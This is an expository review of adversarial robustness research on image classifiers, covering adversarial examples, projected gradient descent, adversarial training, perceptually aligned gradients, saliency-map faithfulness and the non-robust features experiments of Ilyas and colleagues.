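# What adversarial robustness research taught beyond defense

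## Adversarial examples and adversarial training: the background

Adversarial robustness is the branch of machine learning that studies how models behave when someone alters their inputs to make them fail. It centers on adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make a model get them wrong. Most of the work concerns image classifiers, where the change is often too faint for a person to see.

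For most of its history, adversarial robustness research has been about security, with some researchers designing attacks and others training models to withstand them. This work has also produced results with other uses, including classifiers that can generate images, evidence that networks learn from patterns people cannot see, and attack methods that auditors now run on language models. In *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) even called the field one of the main sources of explanations for deep networks.

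### Classifiers, losses and input gradients

An image classifier is a function from pixels to labels. It receives a colour image as a list of numbers, three for each pixel, giving its red, green and blue values. Three datasets recur in this literature. MNIST has small greyscale images of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 has colour images of 32 by 32 pixels (3,072 numbers each) in ten classes such as cat, truck and frog. ImageNet has photographs in a thousand classes, and networks commonly receive each photograph at 224 by 224 pixels (150,528 numbers).

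A neural network passes these numbers through a series of layers, each a fairly simple function with adjustable weights, and outputs one score per class. A final step, called the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The class with the highest probability is the prediction.

The loss is a number that measures how bad a prediction is. Classifiers are usually trained with cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct class. It is close to 0 when that probability is 99% and about 4.6 when it is 1%. Training lowers the average loss over many labelled images. The training program uses calculus to find how fast the loss changes with each weight, then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

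The same calculation works for pixels if we hold the weights fixed and treat the image as the variable. The input gradient is then the direction of change in the image that most increases a chosen output of the model, such as the loss or the score of a single class.

### The first findings

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took an image, picked a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change that would make the network output that label. They succeeded on every image they tried, which contradicted what had seemed a safe assumption, that a network good at recognising objects would not change its answer over a tiny alteration. In one set of pictures, AlexNet, an early deep network for ImageNet, labelled every altered photograph "ostrich", although the alterations were hard to see.

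Random noise reduces a network's accuracy much less than adversarial changes do. On MNIST, a network was still right 51% of the time under noise heavy enough to make the digits hardly readable. Changes about one sixteenth as large, computed for that network, reduced its accuracy to zero.

At first it was unclear why direction mattered so much. Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples sit in rare pockets scattered densely through the space of images. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave a simpler explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). A linear model's score is a weighted sum of the input numbers. If each number moves by a tiny amount ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, the score rises by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of the weights and n is the number of inputs. Each change can be too small to notice, but 150,528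 of them add up to a large change in the score, whereas random changes mostly cancel out. Deep networks are not linear, but their designers keep them nearly linear because that makes them easier to train.

That account suggests an attack that takes very little computation, the fast gradient sign method, which computes the input gradient of the loss once and moves every pixel value by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. On MNIST, with ε at a quarter of the brightness range, it made a network misclassify 89.4% of test images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A change that size is visible, but people can still read the digits easily. The attack treats the network as linear, so it would not work this well if the network were highly non-linear around each image.

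### Budgets and norms

Researchers define "slightly" with a number called the perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest change an attacker may make. The rule for measuring the change is called a norm, and most work uses one of two norms.

The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one number. Images store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers usually rescale to between 0 and 1. A budget of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker move each value up or down by at most 8 of the 255 steps, about 3% of the range, so a value of 128 may end up anywhere between 120 and 136. The attacker may change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture at once. The most common budget is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

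The L2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and it lets the attacker concentrate the change or spread it out. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that an attacker with an L2 budget of 1.0 could change one pixel by 255, ten pixels by 80 each, a hundred by 25 or a thousand by 8. CIFAR-10 studies often use a budget of 0.5, or a little over 2/255 per value when spread evenly. A perturbation that uses the full 8/255 on every value has an L2 length of about 1.7, so budgets in the two norms can't be compared directly.

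Neither norm measures how noticeable a change is to people. Shifting a detailed picture sideways by one pixel can be a large change in both norms, though nobody would mind it. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) say that the right set of allowed changes depends on the domain. Researchers still use the two norms largely because they are easy to compute with.

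### Projected gradient descent

One gradient step is a crude search. The standard attack takes many small ones and goes by the name of projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the field's reference method. In its untargeted form, where any wrong answer will do, it runs as follows for the L∞ norm:

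1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image x.
2. Compute the input gradient of the loss for the correct label y.
3. Move every pixel value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project: reset any value that has moved more than ε from the original to the limit, and any value outside the valid range to its edge.
5. Repeat for a set number of steps. If time allows, start again from other random points and keep the worst result.

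In symbols, with θ for the weights and Π for the projection, each round computes

x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x(t), y)) ].

For the L2 norm, each step follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length. If the perturbation is longer than ε, the projection shrinks it back to length ε. The word "descent" can be confusing because the untargeted attack increases the loss, which is the same as descending its negative. A targeted attack lowers the loss for a chosen wrong label until the model outputs that label.

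PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation within the budget. To check how well it does, Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The searches ended in many different places, but the final loss values were nearly the same. They therefore conjectured that attackers who use only gradients will not do much better than PGD. They also found adversarial perturbations that point against the gradient at the original image, which the linear account does not predict.

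### Adversarial training

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the images as they are. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss within the budget:

minimise over θ: E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

For an image x with label y, the inner part of the expression is the attacker's problem of finding the most damaging perturbation δ. E is the average over images, and the outer part minimizes this average over the weights. In practice, the program runs PGD on each batch against the current weights, then takes a normal training step on the perturbed images. Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps for CIFAR-10, so every update needed seven extra gradient computations. A model trained to resist small perturbations is called a robust model, and one trained in the ordinary way is called a standard model.

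The strength of the inner search affects how well adversarial training works. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on one-step attacks and cut the MNIST error on such attacks from 89.4% to 17.9%, while training on random noise of the same size barely helped. Mądry and colleagues found that when larger perturbations were allowed, networks trained on one-step attacks fitted that attack and had no resistance to PGD. Network size also matters, since small networks trained against PGD predicted the same class for every image.

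Randomized smoothing runs any classifier on many copies of the input, each with random Gaussian noise added, and returns the most frequent answer. Cohen and colleagues proved that no perturbation below a certain L2 length can change that answer, and that this length grows with the amount of noise and with the lead of the top class over the runner-up.

### Robust accuracy and its price

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Since researchers can't try every perturbation, they run strong attacks, usually a suite of four called AutoAttack, and count the images the model still gets right. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) points out that the result is an upper bound on robust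 accuracy, because a better attack may still be found. A smoothing guarantee gives a lower bound, up to a small statistical error, such as the 49% that Cohen and colleagues certified on ImageNet at an L2 budget of 0.5.

A standard CIFAR-10 network in the study by Salvatore and colleagues had 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy at 8/255. The robust network of Mądry and colleagues reached 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack, but its clean accuracy was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same design with standard training. Wu, Song and colleagues have since reported 95.76% clean and 74.97% robust accuracy in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. Much of the improvement came from data. A smaller model of theirs reached 77% clean accuracy when trained only on the real CIFAR-10 images, and 94% when nine tenths of its training images came from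 an image generator.

Robust training still usually lowers ordinary accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) paired 184 of the 186 robust models on a public leaderboard with standard networks of the same or a similar design. On average, the robust models were less accurate by 3.5 points on CIFAR-10 with an L2 budget, 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. About half of the pairs used a similar rather than identical design, and the exact pairs alone give gaps of 4 to 14 points.

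Tsipras and colleagues used a made-up dataset to show that robustness can require giving up some clean accuracy. One feature agrees with the label 95% of the time. Many others are barely informative individually, but their average predicts the label correctly more than 99% of the time, and a small change to each of them reverses that average. Any classifier with 99% clean accuracy on this data has at most 19% robust accuracy. Whether photographs are like this is a separate question that depends on non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse. Adversarial training also does not always lower clean accuracy. On MNIST, it raised clean accuracy when there were few training images.

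### Attack transfer

An adversarial example made for one model often fools another, which is called attack transfer. Szegedy and colleagues measured it in their first paper. They split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained separate networks on each. Perturbations made for one network caused an error rate of 5.9% in a network trained on the other half, compared with 2.4% for random noise of similar size. When they enlarged the perturbations by somewhat more than half, the error rate rose to 43%, while noise of that size still caused under 3%.

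So at least part of what an attack exploits is not specific to one network. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks trained on the same task end up with similar weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed that they learn the same non-robust features. Transfer also depends on how the models were trained. Seven-step attacks computed on a standard copy hardly lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' robust CIFAR-10 network, which stayed at 86.0%, but attacks computed on a separately trained robust copy lowered it to 64.2%.

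### One operation, several uses

PGD changes an input by gradient steps to raise or lower some number. Nothing in the method is specific to attacks, and its uses depend on which number is chosen and on the model.

| What the steps change | Starting point and limit | Model | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on the correct label, upward | A photograph, small budget | The model under test | Attack |
| Loss on the correct label, upward | A training image, small budget | The model in training, at every update | Adversarial training |
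| Probability of a chosen class, upward | Noise or a photograph, large budget or none | A robust model | Visualisation |
| Probability of a chosen class, upward | Noise, no budget | Any model whose grasp of the class is in doubt | Audit |
| Distance to another image's representation (the network's internal numbers), downward | Noise or an unrelated image | Robust or standard | Inspecting the representation, building datasets |

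Salvatore and colleagues started from pure noise and adjusted the image until the model gave a class such as "cat" a probability above 90%. With a standard network, the result still looked like noise. They estimate that the images such a network classifies as cats vary in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, compared with roughly 20 for real photographs of a class. With a robust model, similar steps tend to add things people recognise, a property known as perceptually aligned gradients.

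The search procedure also affects how adversarial images look. When other researchers published geometric images that networks misclassified with high confidence, Goodfellow and colleagues replied that the patterns came from how the search was set up, since one gradient step from random noise could fool a network just as well. For any image made with gradient steps, it is similarly unclear how much comes from the model and how much from the method.

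Researchers have gone about answering that, and finding out what the tools are worth, with several kinds of evidence:

- inspection of trained models, through their gradients and the images that gradient steps produce
- training on datasets altered to keep or remove certain patterns
- mathematical models, and toy networks small enough to analyse closely
- benchmarks of robust classifiers as image generators and as starting points for new tasks
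- experiments on people and recordings from brains
- case studies of model failures, and tests with deliberately planted flaws
- audits of language models

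## Inspecting robust models: gradients and inverted images

Researchers saw the first sign that adversarial training does more than protect a model when they displayed trained networks' gradients as pictures. They then followed those gradients to see what images resulted.

### Gradients that trace objects

Tsipras and colleagues compared standard and robust networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's thousand classes into a few broad ones such as dog, bird and insect. For each test image, they computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and displayed it as an image after only clipping extreme values and rescaling. The gradients looked like noise for standard networks, but for robust networks they followed the edges of the object and other parts that matter to people.

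A gradient only describes the effect of very small changes to an image, so "Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy" also ran PGD with budgets far larger than those used in training. On Restricted ImageNet, the L2 budget was 1 in training and 40 in the attack. On CIFAR-10, it was 0.314 in training and 4.7 in the attack. Attacking a standard network produced the original photograph with noise on it. Attacking a robust network often produced something that looked like a different class, even though the attack was untargeted and nobody had chosen that class. Blending the original with the attacked image in varying proportions gave a fairly smooth transition from one class to the other.

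Tsipras and colleagues suggested that because people ignore small perturbations, a network that has learned to ignore them too should depend on features closer to the ones people use. They called these experiments exploratory. A more recent mathematical explanation is off-manifold robustness, which *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) cites as a reason for using robust networks to make realistic edits that change a classifier's answer.

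### Inverting a representation

In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019), Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues examined the network's representation, the numbers from which its last layer computes the class scores. If two images have the same representation, the network gives them the same scores.

Representation inversion starts with a target image x and an unrelated starting image x₀. It then looks for a change δ to the starting image that brings its representation as close as possible to the target's:

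minimise over δ: ‖ g(x₀ + δ) − g(x) ‖₂, and return x′ = x₀ + δ.

Here g(x) is the representation of x. Engstrom and colleagues ran 10,000 PGD steps with an L2 budget of 1,000, which imposed no limit because two images of ImageNet size can differ by at most about 388. The networks were ResNet-50s, a common 50-layer design, and the robust one was trained with an L2 budget of 3.

With the standard network, the search ended at an image that had nearly the same representation as the target but still looked like the starting image. The robust network produced an image that looked like the target, though not an exact copy. This held whether the search started from another photograph or from noise, and also for targets from classes that were missing from the training data. The robust network had only learned to separate nine broad groups, so its representation held more information about an image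 than that task required.

They also measured the difference by limiting how far the search could move from the starting image and recording how close it got to the target's representation. A small move was enough for a close match with the standard network, but the robust network required a move much larger than the training budget of 3. Adversarial training therefore affected the representation well beyond that budget.

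Inversion also gives a way to interpolate between two photographs x₁ and x₂. The program mixes their representations and searches for an image that matches the mixture:

minimise over x: ‖ λ·g(x₁) + (1 − λ)·g(x₂) − g(x) ‖₂, for values of λ between 0 and 1.

Mixing the pixels of two images produces a double exposure, with both objects visible at once, whereas the robust network produced plausible in-between images. With the standard network, the search started from the double exposure and barely changed it.

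A related technique, feature visualisation, uses gradient steps to find an image that makes one number in the representation as large as possible. On standard networks, this usually produces patterns that mean nothing to people. Researchers therefore add image priors, rules that favour natural-looking images. For example, they randomly shift the image during the search or allow only images that a generator can make. The pictures improve, but it becomes hard to tell which parts come from the network and which from the rules.

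Engstrom and colleagues maximised individual activations of the robust network without using the priors. Each activation produced the same recognisable feature from different starting images, and the test photographs that activated it most also contained that feature. By stopping the optimisation early, they could add stripes or red limbs to a photograph while keeping the rest of it. In tests with people, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) found that visualisations explained the units of a robust ResNet-50 better than those of a standard one, but that natural example photographs were far more helpful than either set of visualisations.

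Even when the search uses no priors, adversarial training puts one into the network. Engstrom and colleagues describe robustness as a prior in their paper's title. The pictures are therefore evidence about the robust network, which is a different and less accurate model than the standard one. On the full ImageNet, its clean accuracy was 57.9%, compared with 76.1% for the standard ResNet-50.

### Other routes to aligned gradients

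These results could have been a side effect of PGD training, since the same algorithm made both the training images and the pictures. In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (2019), Kaur, Cohen and Lipton tested this with randomized smoothing. They trained their network on images with random noise added, without using any adversarial examples.

In one experiment, researchers altered ImageNet photographs by following the gradient that raised the score of a chosen target class, with an L2 budget of 40. A standard network produced a grainy version of the original, while an adversarially trained network and a smoothed one both produced images with visible features of the target class. When the smoothing used a lot of noise, the search tended to produce a single object, and when it used little noise, parts of the object were scattered across the image.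 Images generated from scratch often lacked overall coherence. For example, one picture of a solar dish showed several overlapping dishes.

So adversarial training is not necessary for the effect. With smoothing, however, each step averages the gradient over 20 noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad, an established method for cleaning up the gradients of standard networks, also averages over noisy copies, so some of the improvement may come from the averaging and some from what the network learned.

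In *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020) asked how robust a network must be for its gradients to align with human perception. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with L∞ budgets from 1/255 to 8/255 and attacked them with ten PGD steps.

| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at 4/255 | Accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard) | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
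| 1/255 | 91.0% | 34.3% | 4.5% |
| 2/255 | 90.9% | 50.8% | 14.4% |
| 4/255 | 89.8% | 61.3% | 27.3% |
| 8/255 | 87.3% | 74.0% | 47.4% |

The gradients visibly matched the image at every budget, including 1/255. Untargeted attacks at 32/255 turned a cat into a dog and a frog into a deer, whereas on the standard network they only added noise. So a network with 4.5% robust accuracy at the usual budget can have aligned gradients without losing clean accuracy. Such a network still has some robustness, since it correctly classifies a third of the images under attacks four times larger than those it trained on, while the standard network gets almost none right.

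Small budgets also did best in a practical test. Aggarwal and colleagues trained networks to name bird species, then used a heat map of each network's activity to draw a box around the bird. The box overlapped the true one well enough in 60.4% of images for the standard network, 77.9% for the network trained with the smallest of three budgets, and 69.9% for the one trained with the largest. In another test, networks trained on photographs of house numbers had to read MNIST digits. Adversarial training with a budget of 1/255 raised accuracy from 54.0% to 76.0%, but training with random noise raised it to 74.7%, so most of the gain did not depend on adversarial examples.

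### Training for aligned gradients directly

If robust networks have aligned gradients, a network with aligned gradients might also be robust. In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* (2023), Ganz, Kawar and Elad tested this without showing the network any perturbed images. They added a second term to the ordinary loss:

L = cross-entropy + λ · Σₜ [ 1 − cos( ∇ₓ f(x)ₜ , v(x, t) ) ].

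For each class t, ∇ₓ f(x)ₜ is the gradient of that class's score, and v(x, t) is a direction that should make the image x look more like class t. The cosine is 1 when the two point the same way, so the term penalises gradients that point elsewhere, with weight λ.

No dataset contains the "right" directions, so they tried four substitutes. In three of them, v points from the image towards an example of the class, which was either one arbitrary training image, the average of all the class's training images, or the most similar image from a sample of the class. The fourth used a diffusion model, an image generator that learns which direction makes a noisy image more realistic. Such a model can estimate that direction with or without a class label. By Bayes' rule, the difference between the two is the direction that makes the label more probable:

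∇ₓ log p(t | x) = ∇ₓ log p(x | t) − ∇ₓ log p(x).

They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack. For a ResNet-18, a smaller network of the same family as ResNet-50, the CIFAR-10 results were as follows.

| Training | Clean accuracy | L2 budget 0.5 | L∞ budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Aligned to one image per class | 79.5% | 46.6% | 13.5% |
| Aligned to the class average | 81.4% | 47.3% | 11.2% |
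| Aligned to a similar image | 80.7% | 42.1% | 7.5% |
| Aligned to diffusion-model directions | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
| Adversarial training, L2 | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |
| Adversarial training, L∞ | 82.5% | 56.6% | 37.6% |

Alignment alone gave much of the robustness of adversarial training but reduced clean accuracy more. In some other settings, it did better than adversarial training. On STL, a dataset with only 5,000 training images, the diffusion-model version had 74.8% clean and 66.0% robust accuracy under L2 attacks, compared with 55.0% and 46.0% for L2 adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, when the L2 budget doubled to 1.0, its robust accuracy was 30.4%, compared with 18.8% for adversarial training. Raising λ made the gradients look more meaningful and the networks more robust.

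The results show that constraining gradients at the training images can make a model robust. They are weaker evidence that robustness depends on the gradients being *meaningful*. The average of thousands of CIFAR-10 photographs is a blur, and a single arbitrary photograph is a poor guide to how any other image should change, yet both targets gave robust accuracy of around 47% under L2 attacks. With both targets, the required direction changes smoothly from one image to the next, which may explain the robustness at least as well. A small test by Ganz and colleagues, which used points in a plane instead of images, fits this explanation. Aligning gradients to a nearby example of the other class moved the decision boundary away from the data and raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 75.5%.

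### Whether a meaningful gradient is a faithful explanation

People use input gradients to explain individual predictions. A saliency map marks the pixels that most influence the model's answer, and the simplest kind marks those with the largest gradients. A map that traces a dog's outline can look convincing even if the model relied on something else.

In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021), Shah, Jain and Netrapalli tested the assumption behind such maps, which is that pixels with larger gradients matter more to the prediction. Their procedure, DiffROAR, has four steps:

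1. Train a standard or robust model and rank the pixels of every image by the size of their gradient.
2. Make two altered copies of the dataset. One keeps only the top-ranked k% of pixels in each image and sets the rest to zero, and the other keeps only the bottom k%.
3. Train a new network of the same design on each copy.
4. Subtract the test accuracy of the bottom-k% network from that of the top-k% network.

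A positive result means the large-gradient pixels carry more information about the label. A random ranking gives zero on average. The model is retrained because the original has never seen mostly blank images, so its accuracy on them could fall regardless of which pixels were missing.

For standard ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, the result was negative whenever k was below 40%, meaning that the pixels with the largest gradients were worse for telling the classes apart than those with the smallest. But a simple standard network trained on house numbers had positive results throughout. Robust networks had positive results on all four datasets, and larger training budgets gave larger differences.

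DiffROAR measures which pixels are useful to a new network, but the original network may have used different ones. Shah and colleagues therefore built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which they could tell which part of each image a network used. Each image has two blocks, stacked in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other contains the same kind of line pattern whatever the class. Standard and robust networks both reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the pattern almost never changed a prediction, so neither kind relied on it. Even so, the standard networks had large gradients on both blocks, while the robust networks had them only on the digit.

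When the digit was always in the top block, the standard networks' gradients were correct too. Shah and colleagues call the problem feature leakage, meaning that the gradient for one image also marks places where *other* images are informative. They proved that this happens in a simplified setting, for a very wide network with one hidden layer. Its gradient is equally large at every position where the signal can occur, even though each example contains the signal at only one.

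In such a case, the standard network's gradient correctly gives the effect of a small change to each pixel, and a change in the wrong block can matter to a network that has learned to look for digits in both blocks. But it is a mistake to read that sensitivity as a record of the evidence in this particular image. Robust training makes this reading safer, at least in the cases that Shah and colleagues tried. Their paper left open how it prevents leakage.

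Another objection is that a standard classifier's gradients can be altered arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy, as Srinivas and Fleuret showed in 2021. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites this result and argues that robust classifiers resist such changes because their training loss depends on their gradients. That argument works for the gradient of the loss, but not for the gradient of a single class score. Adding the same image-dependent amount to every class's score changes each score's gradient but leaves all the probabilities unchanged, under attack or not. In practice this may not matter much, since Shah and colleagues got the same results with both kinds of gradient.

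### Sparse and stable saliency maps

Robust networks' saliency maps are often sparse, with a few pixels standing out and most close to zero. In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026), Lunk, Garreau and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Even small L∞ training budgets, which hardly affected clean accuracy, made the gradients sparser. In a further comparison, training with an L2 budget did not increase sparsity. Their mathematical explanation is that L∞ training acts like a penalty on the sum of the gradient's absolute values, which tends to push many of them to zero.

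If sparsity depends on the norm, a sparse gradient map may make the model appear to have found the few pixels that count partly because of the attack the researcher chose. Sparsity is also separate from perceptual alignment, because Engstrom and colleagues inverted networks trained with an L2 budget.

An explanation should also be stable, since one that changes completely when the image barely changes is of little use. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) compared standard and adversarially trained networks on 1,000 test images each from Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and ImageNette (ten easy ImageNet classes). Adversarial training made the maps sparser and more stable against random noise added to the image. On CIFAR-10, the Gini index, which measures sparsity from 0 to 1, rose from 0.49 to 0.68.

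A second measure of stability, relative output stability, got worse. It divides the change in the map by the change in the model's class scores, and lower values are better. It rose from 11.03 to 13.12 on Fashion-MNIST and from 2.33 to 2.55 on CIFAR-10. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that robust networks' explanations can shift even when their outputs barely change. Part of the rise may come from the measure itself, because robust training also makes the scores change less, which shrinks the denominator.

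Their remedy is to blur the network's internal feature maps during adversarial training. After the first block of layers, the network applies a Gaussian blur to each map, mixes the blurred maps with learned weights, and adds the result to the originals. This kept nearly all the sparsity and lowered the Fashion-MNIST figure to 11.77. On CIFAR-10, the figure for plain gradients only fell from 2.55 to 2.54. The figure stayed above the standard network's on all three datasets, so the blur undid only some of the damage. The 65 graduate students who rated the maps preferred the blurred version.

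Adversarial training made the maps look much cleaner but changed their faithfulness scores much less. Bhusal and colleagues removed the pixels that a map ranked highest and measured how far accuracy fell. A larger fall gave a higher score. For plain gradients, adversarial training moved the score from 0.22 to 0.21 on Fashion-MNIST and from 0.20 to 0.23 on CIFAR-10, and left it at 0.13 on ImageNette. Scores for integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one, improved more on CIFAR-10 and ImageNette. These results are less favourable to robust networks than those of Shah and colleagues, but the two tests differ in several ways, including the retraining, so the results don't directly contradict each other.

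### Limits of visual inspection

Most of the evidence for aligned gradients is pictures that the researchers judged themselves. Ganz and colleagues say that the property is qualitative and has no quantitative metric. They add that one is hard to define because there are countless equally good ways to make an image look more like a dog, so no single gradient is the correct one to compare against. The available metrics measure related properties, such as sparsity, stability or the usefulness of the top-ranked pixels.

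Both Engstrom and colleagues and Kaur and colleagues show many randomly chosen examples, which reduces the concern about cherry-picking. But researchers also choose how to generate the images, and Kaur and colleagues maximised the target class's raw score instead of minimising the cross-entropy loss because the images looked better. That is reasonable for making pictures, but it means the apparent strength of the effect depends partly on the researchers' visual judgement.

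A clear feature visualisation can also be misleading. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built networks whose feature visualisations showed arbitrary patterns unrelated to how the networks processed natural images. They also found that unmodified networks process feature visualisations very differently from natural images. An image made by gradient steps is better evidence when natural images support the same conclusion, so it matters that Engstrom and colleagues compared their visualisations with the test photographs that activated the same features.

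Nearly all of these networks are image classifiers, and most are convolutional networks, which scan an image with small learned filters. Ganz and colleagues also trained vision transformers, a newer design that splits an image into patches, but only on small images. Bhusal and colleagues note that their method is untested on transformers and on models that combine vision with language. Images are also unusually easy to study this way, because anyone can look at a changed photograph and say what it resembles. For inputs such as sensor readings or genetic sequences, "perceptually aligned" has no obvious meaning.

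## Training on altered datasets: the non-robust features experiments

A standard network's gradient may look like noise either because the network is sensitive to patterns unrelated to the task, or because it relies on patterns that predict the label but that people can't see. Looking at more gradients does not settle which is true, so Ilyas and colleagues changed the training data. They built datasets in which only certain patterns predicted the label, trained new networks on them, and measured the networks' accuracy on ordinary test images.

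### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a score for how furry the image looks. They scale each feature so that its average over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. With two classes, written y = +1 and y = −1, and a set Δ of allowed perturbations, a feature is

- ρ-useful if E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0, so that it tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other
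- γ-robustly useful if E[ min over δ in Δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ for some γ > 0, so that it still predicts the label after an attacker has picked the worst perturbation for each image
- useful but non-robust if it is ρ-useful for some ρ well above 0 but not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0, so that an attacker can reverse its relation to the label.

The calculation is easy for a linear feature, f(x) = a·x. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, shows that its usefulness under attack is its ordinary usefulness minus a penalty. With an L2 budget of ε, this comes to

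E[ y · f(x) ] − ε · ‖a‖₂.

Suppose two features each have a usefulness of 0.6, and an attacker can shift the first by 0.1 and the second by 1. Under attack, the first feature's usefulness falls to 0.5 and the second's falls to −0.4, so the second now points to the wrong class.

A classifier in this framework adds up weighted features and predicts the class from the sign of the total. Standard training weights features only by how well they predict the label, so the classifier may rely on a faint pattern as much as on fur if both predict "dog" equally well. Adversarial training makes the classifier rely more on fur, because the attacker changes the faint pattern to indicate the wrong class.

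### The robust dataset

To test this, Ilyas and colleagues wanted a version of CIFAR-10 in which only robust features predicted the label. Nobody can list the features in a photograph, so they used the ones that an adversarially trained network had learned. For each training image x, they picked another training image at random and used representation inversion to change it until that network's representation of it matched that of x. They then gave the resulting image x's label.

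The search starts from a random image, and any feature that the robust network doesn't use should stay roughly as it was in that image. Because the starting image has no connection to the label, learning these features should not help a new network predict the label. This assumes that the search doesn't change these features, which Ilyas and colleagues could not check directly.

They then trained a new network on these images without adversarial examples. For comparison, they built a "non-robust dataset" by the same procedure, but with a standard network's representation. Its images mostly look like the random starting images, so their labels look wrong to people.

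| Training images | Training method | Clean accuracy | L2 budget 0.25 | L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Standard | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Robust dataset | Standard | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Non-robust dataset | Standard | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Standard training can produce a fairly robust network on a suitable dataset. Attacks with up to 2,500 PGD steps lowered the robust accuracy by no more than two percentage points. Results were similar when the new network had a different architecture from the one used to build the dataset, so the images weren't just encoding the first network's weights.

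The network trained on the robust dataset was still much less robust than the adversarially trained one. Part of the gap comes from the difference between processed and ordinary images. At a budget of 0.25, robust accuracy was 77.3% on the processed training images, 62.5% on test images processed the same way, and 48.3% on ordinary test images.

### Learning from perturbations with wrong labels

A second pair of datasets tested whether non-robust features are enough by themselves to classify ordinary photographs. Ilyas and colleagues made them as follows:

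1. Train a standard network on the original images.
2. Choose a target class for each training image.
3. Run 100 targeted PGD steps to make the network assign the image to the target class, with an L2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3 on Restricted ImageNet.
4. Label the perturbed image with the target class.
5. Train a new network from scratch on the perturbed images and their new labels, and test it on ordinary images with correct labels.

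In the random-target set, each target was picked at random from all the classes. In the fixed-target set, the target was always the next class in the list, so every cat was labeled "deer" and every dog was labeled "frog". To a person, nearly all the labels in the random-target set and all the labels in the fixed-target set would look wrong.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
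| Original images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The Restricted ImageNet figures are harder to interpret because 118 of its 203 ImageNet classes are dogs. If the test images have the same proportions, always answering "dog" would score about 58%. However, a network could not have learned to do this from either altered set. Random targets make all the labels about equally common, and fixed targets label all dog images as one other class, which makes up at most a tenth of the test images.

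The fixed-target set is the stronger test because its visible content is misleading, whereas in the random-target set the visible content is unrelated to the label. Every visible cat in the fixed-target set is labeled "deer", so a network could fit the training data perfectly by learning what cats look like and calling them deer. It would then get almost every ordinary test image wrong. The new network instead gave the correct label for 43.7% of CIFAR-10 test images and the shifted label for only 16.2%. It had relied more on the faint perturbations than on the visible animals and vehicles, even though both predicted the training labels.

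Ilyas and colleagues also repeated the experiment with perturbations computed on a robust network. A new network trained on the fixed-target version then gave the correct label 5.8% of the time and the shifted label 65.5% of the time. Under the same size limit, the robust network's perturbations contained little that the new network could use, and it learned the visible content instead.

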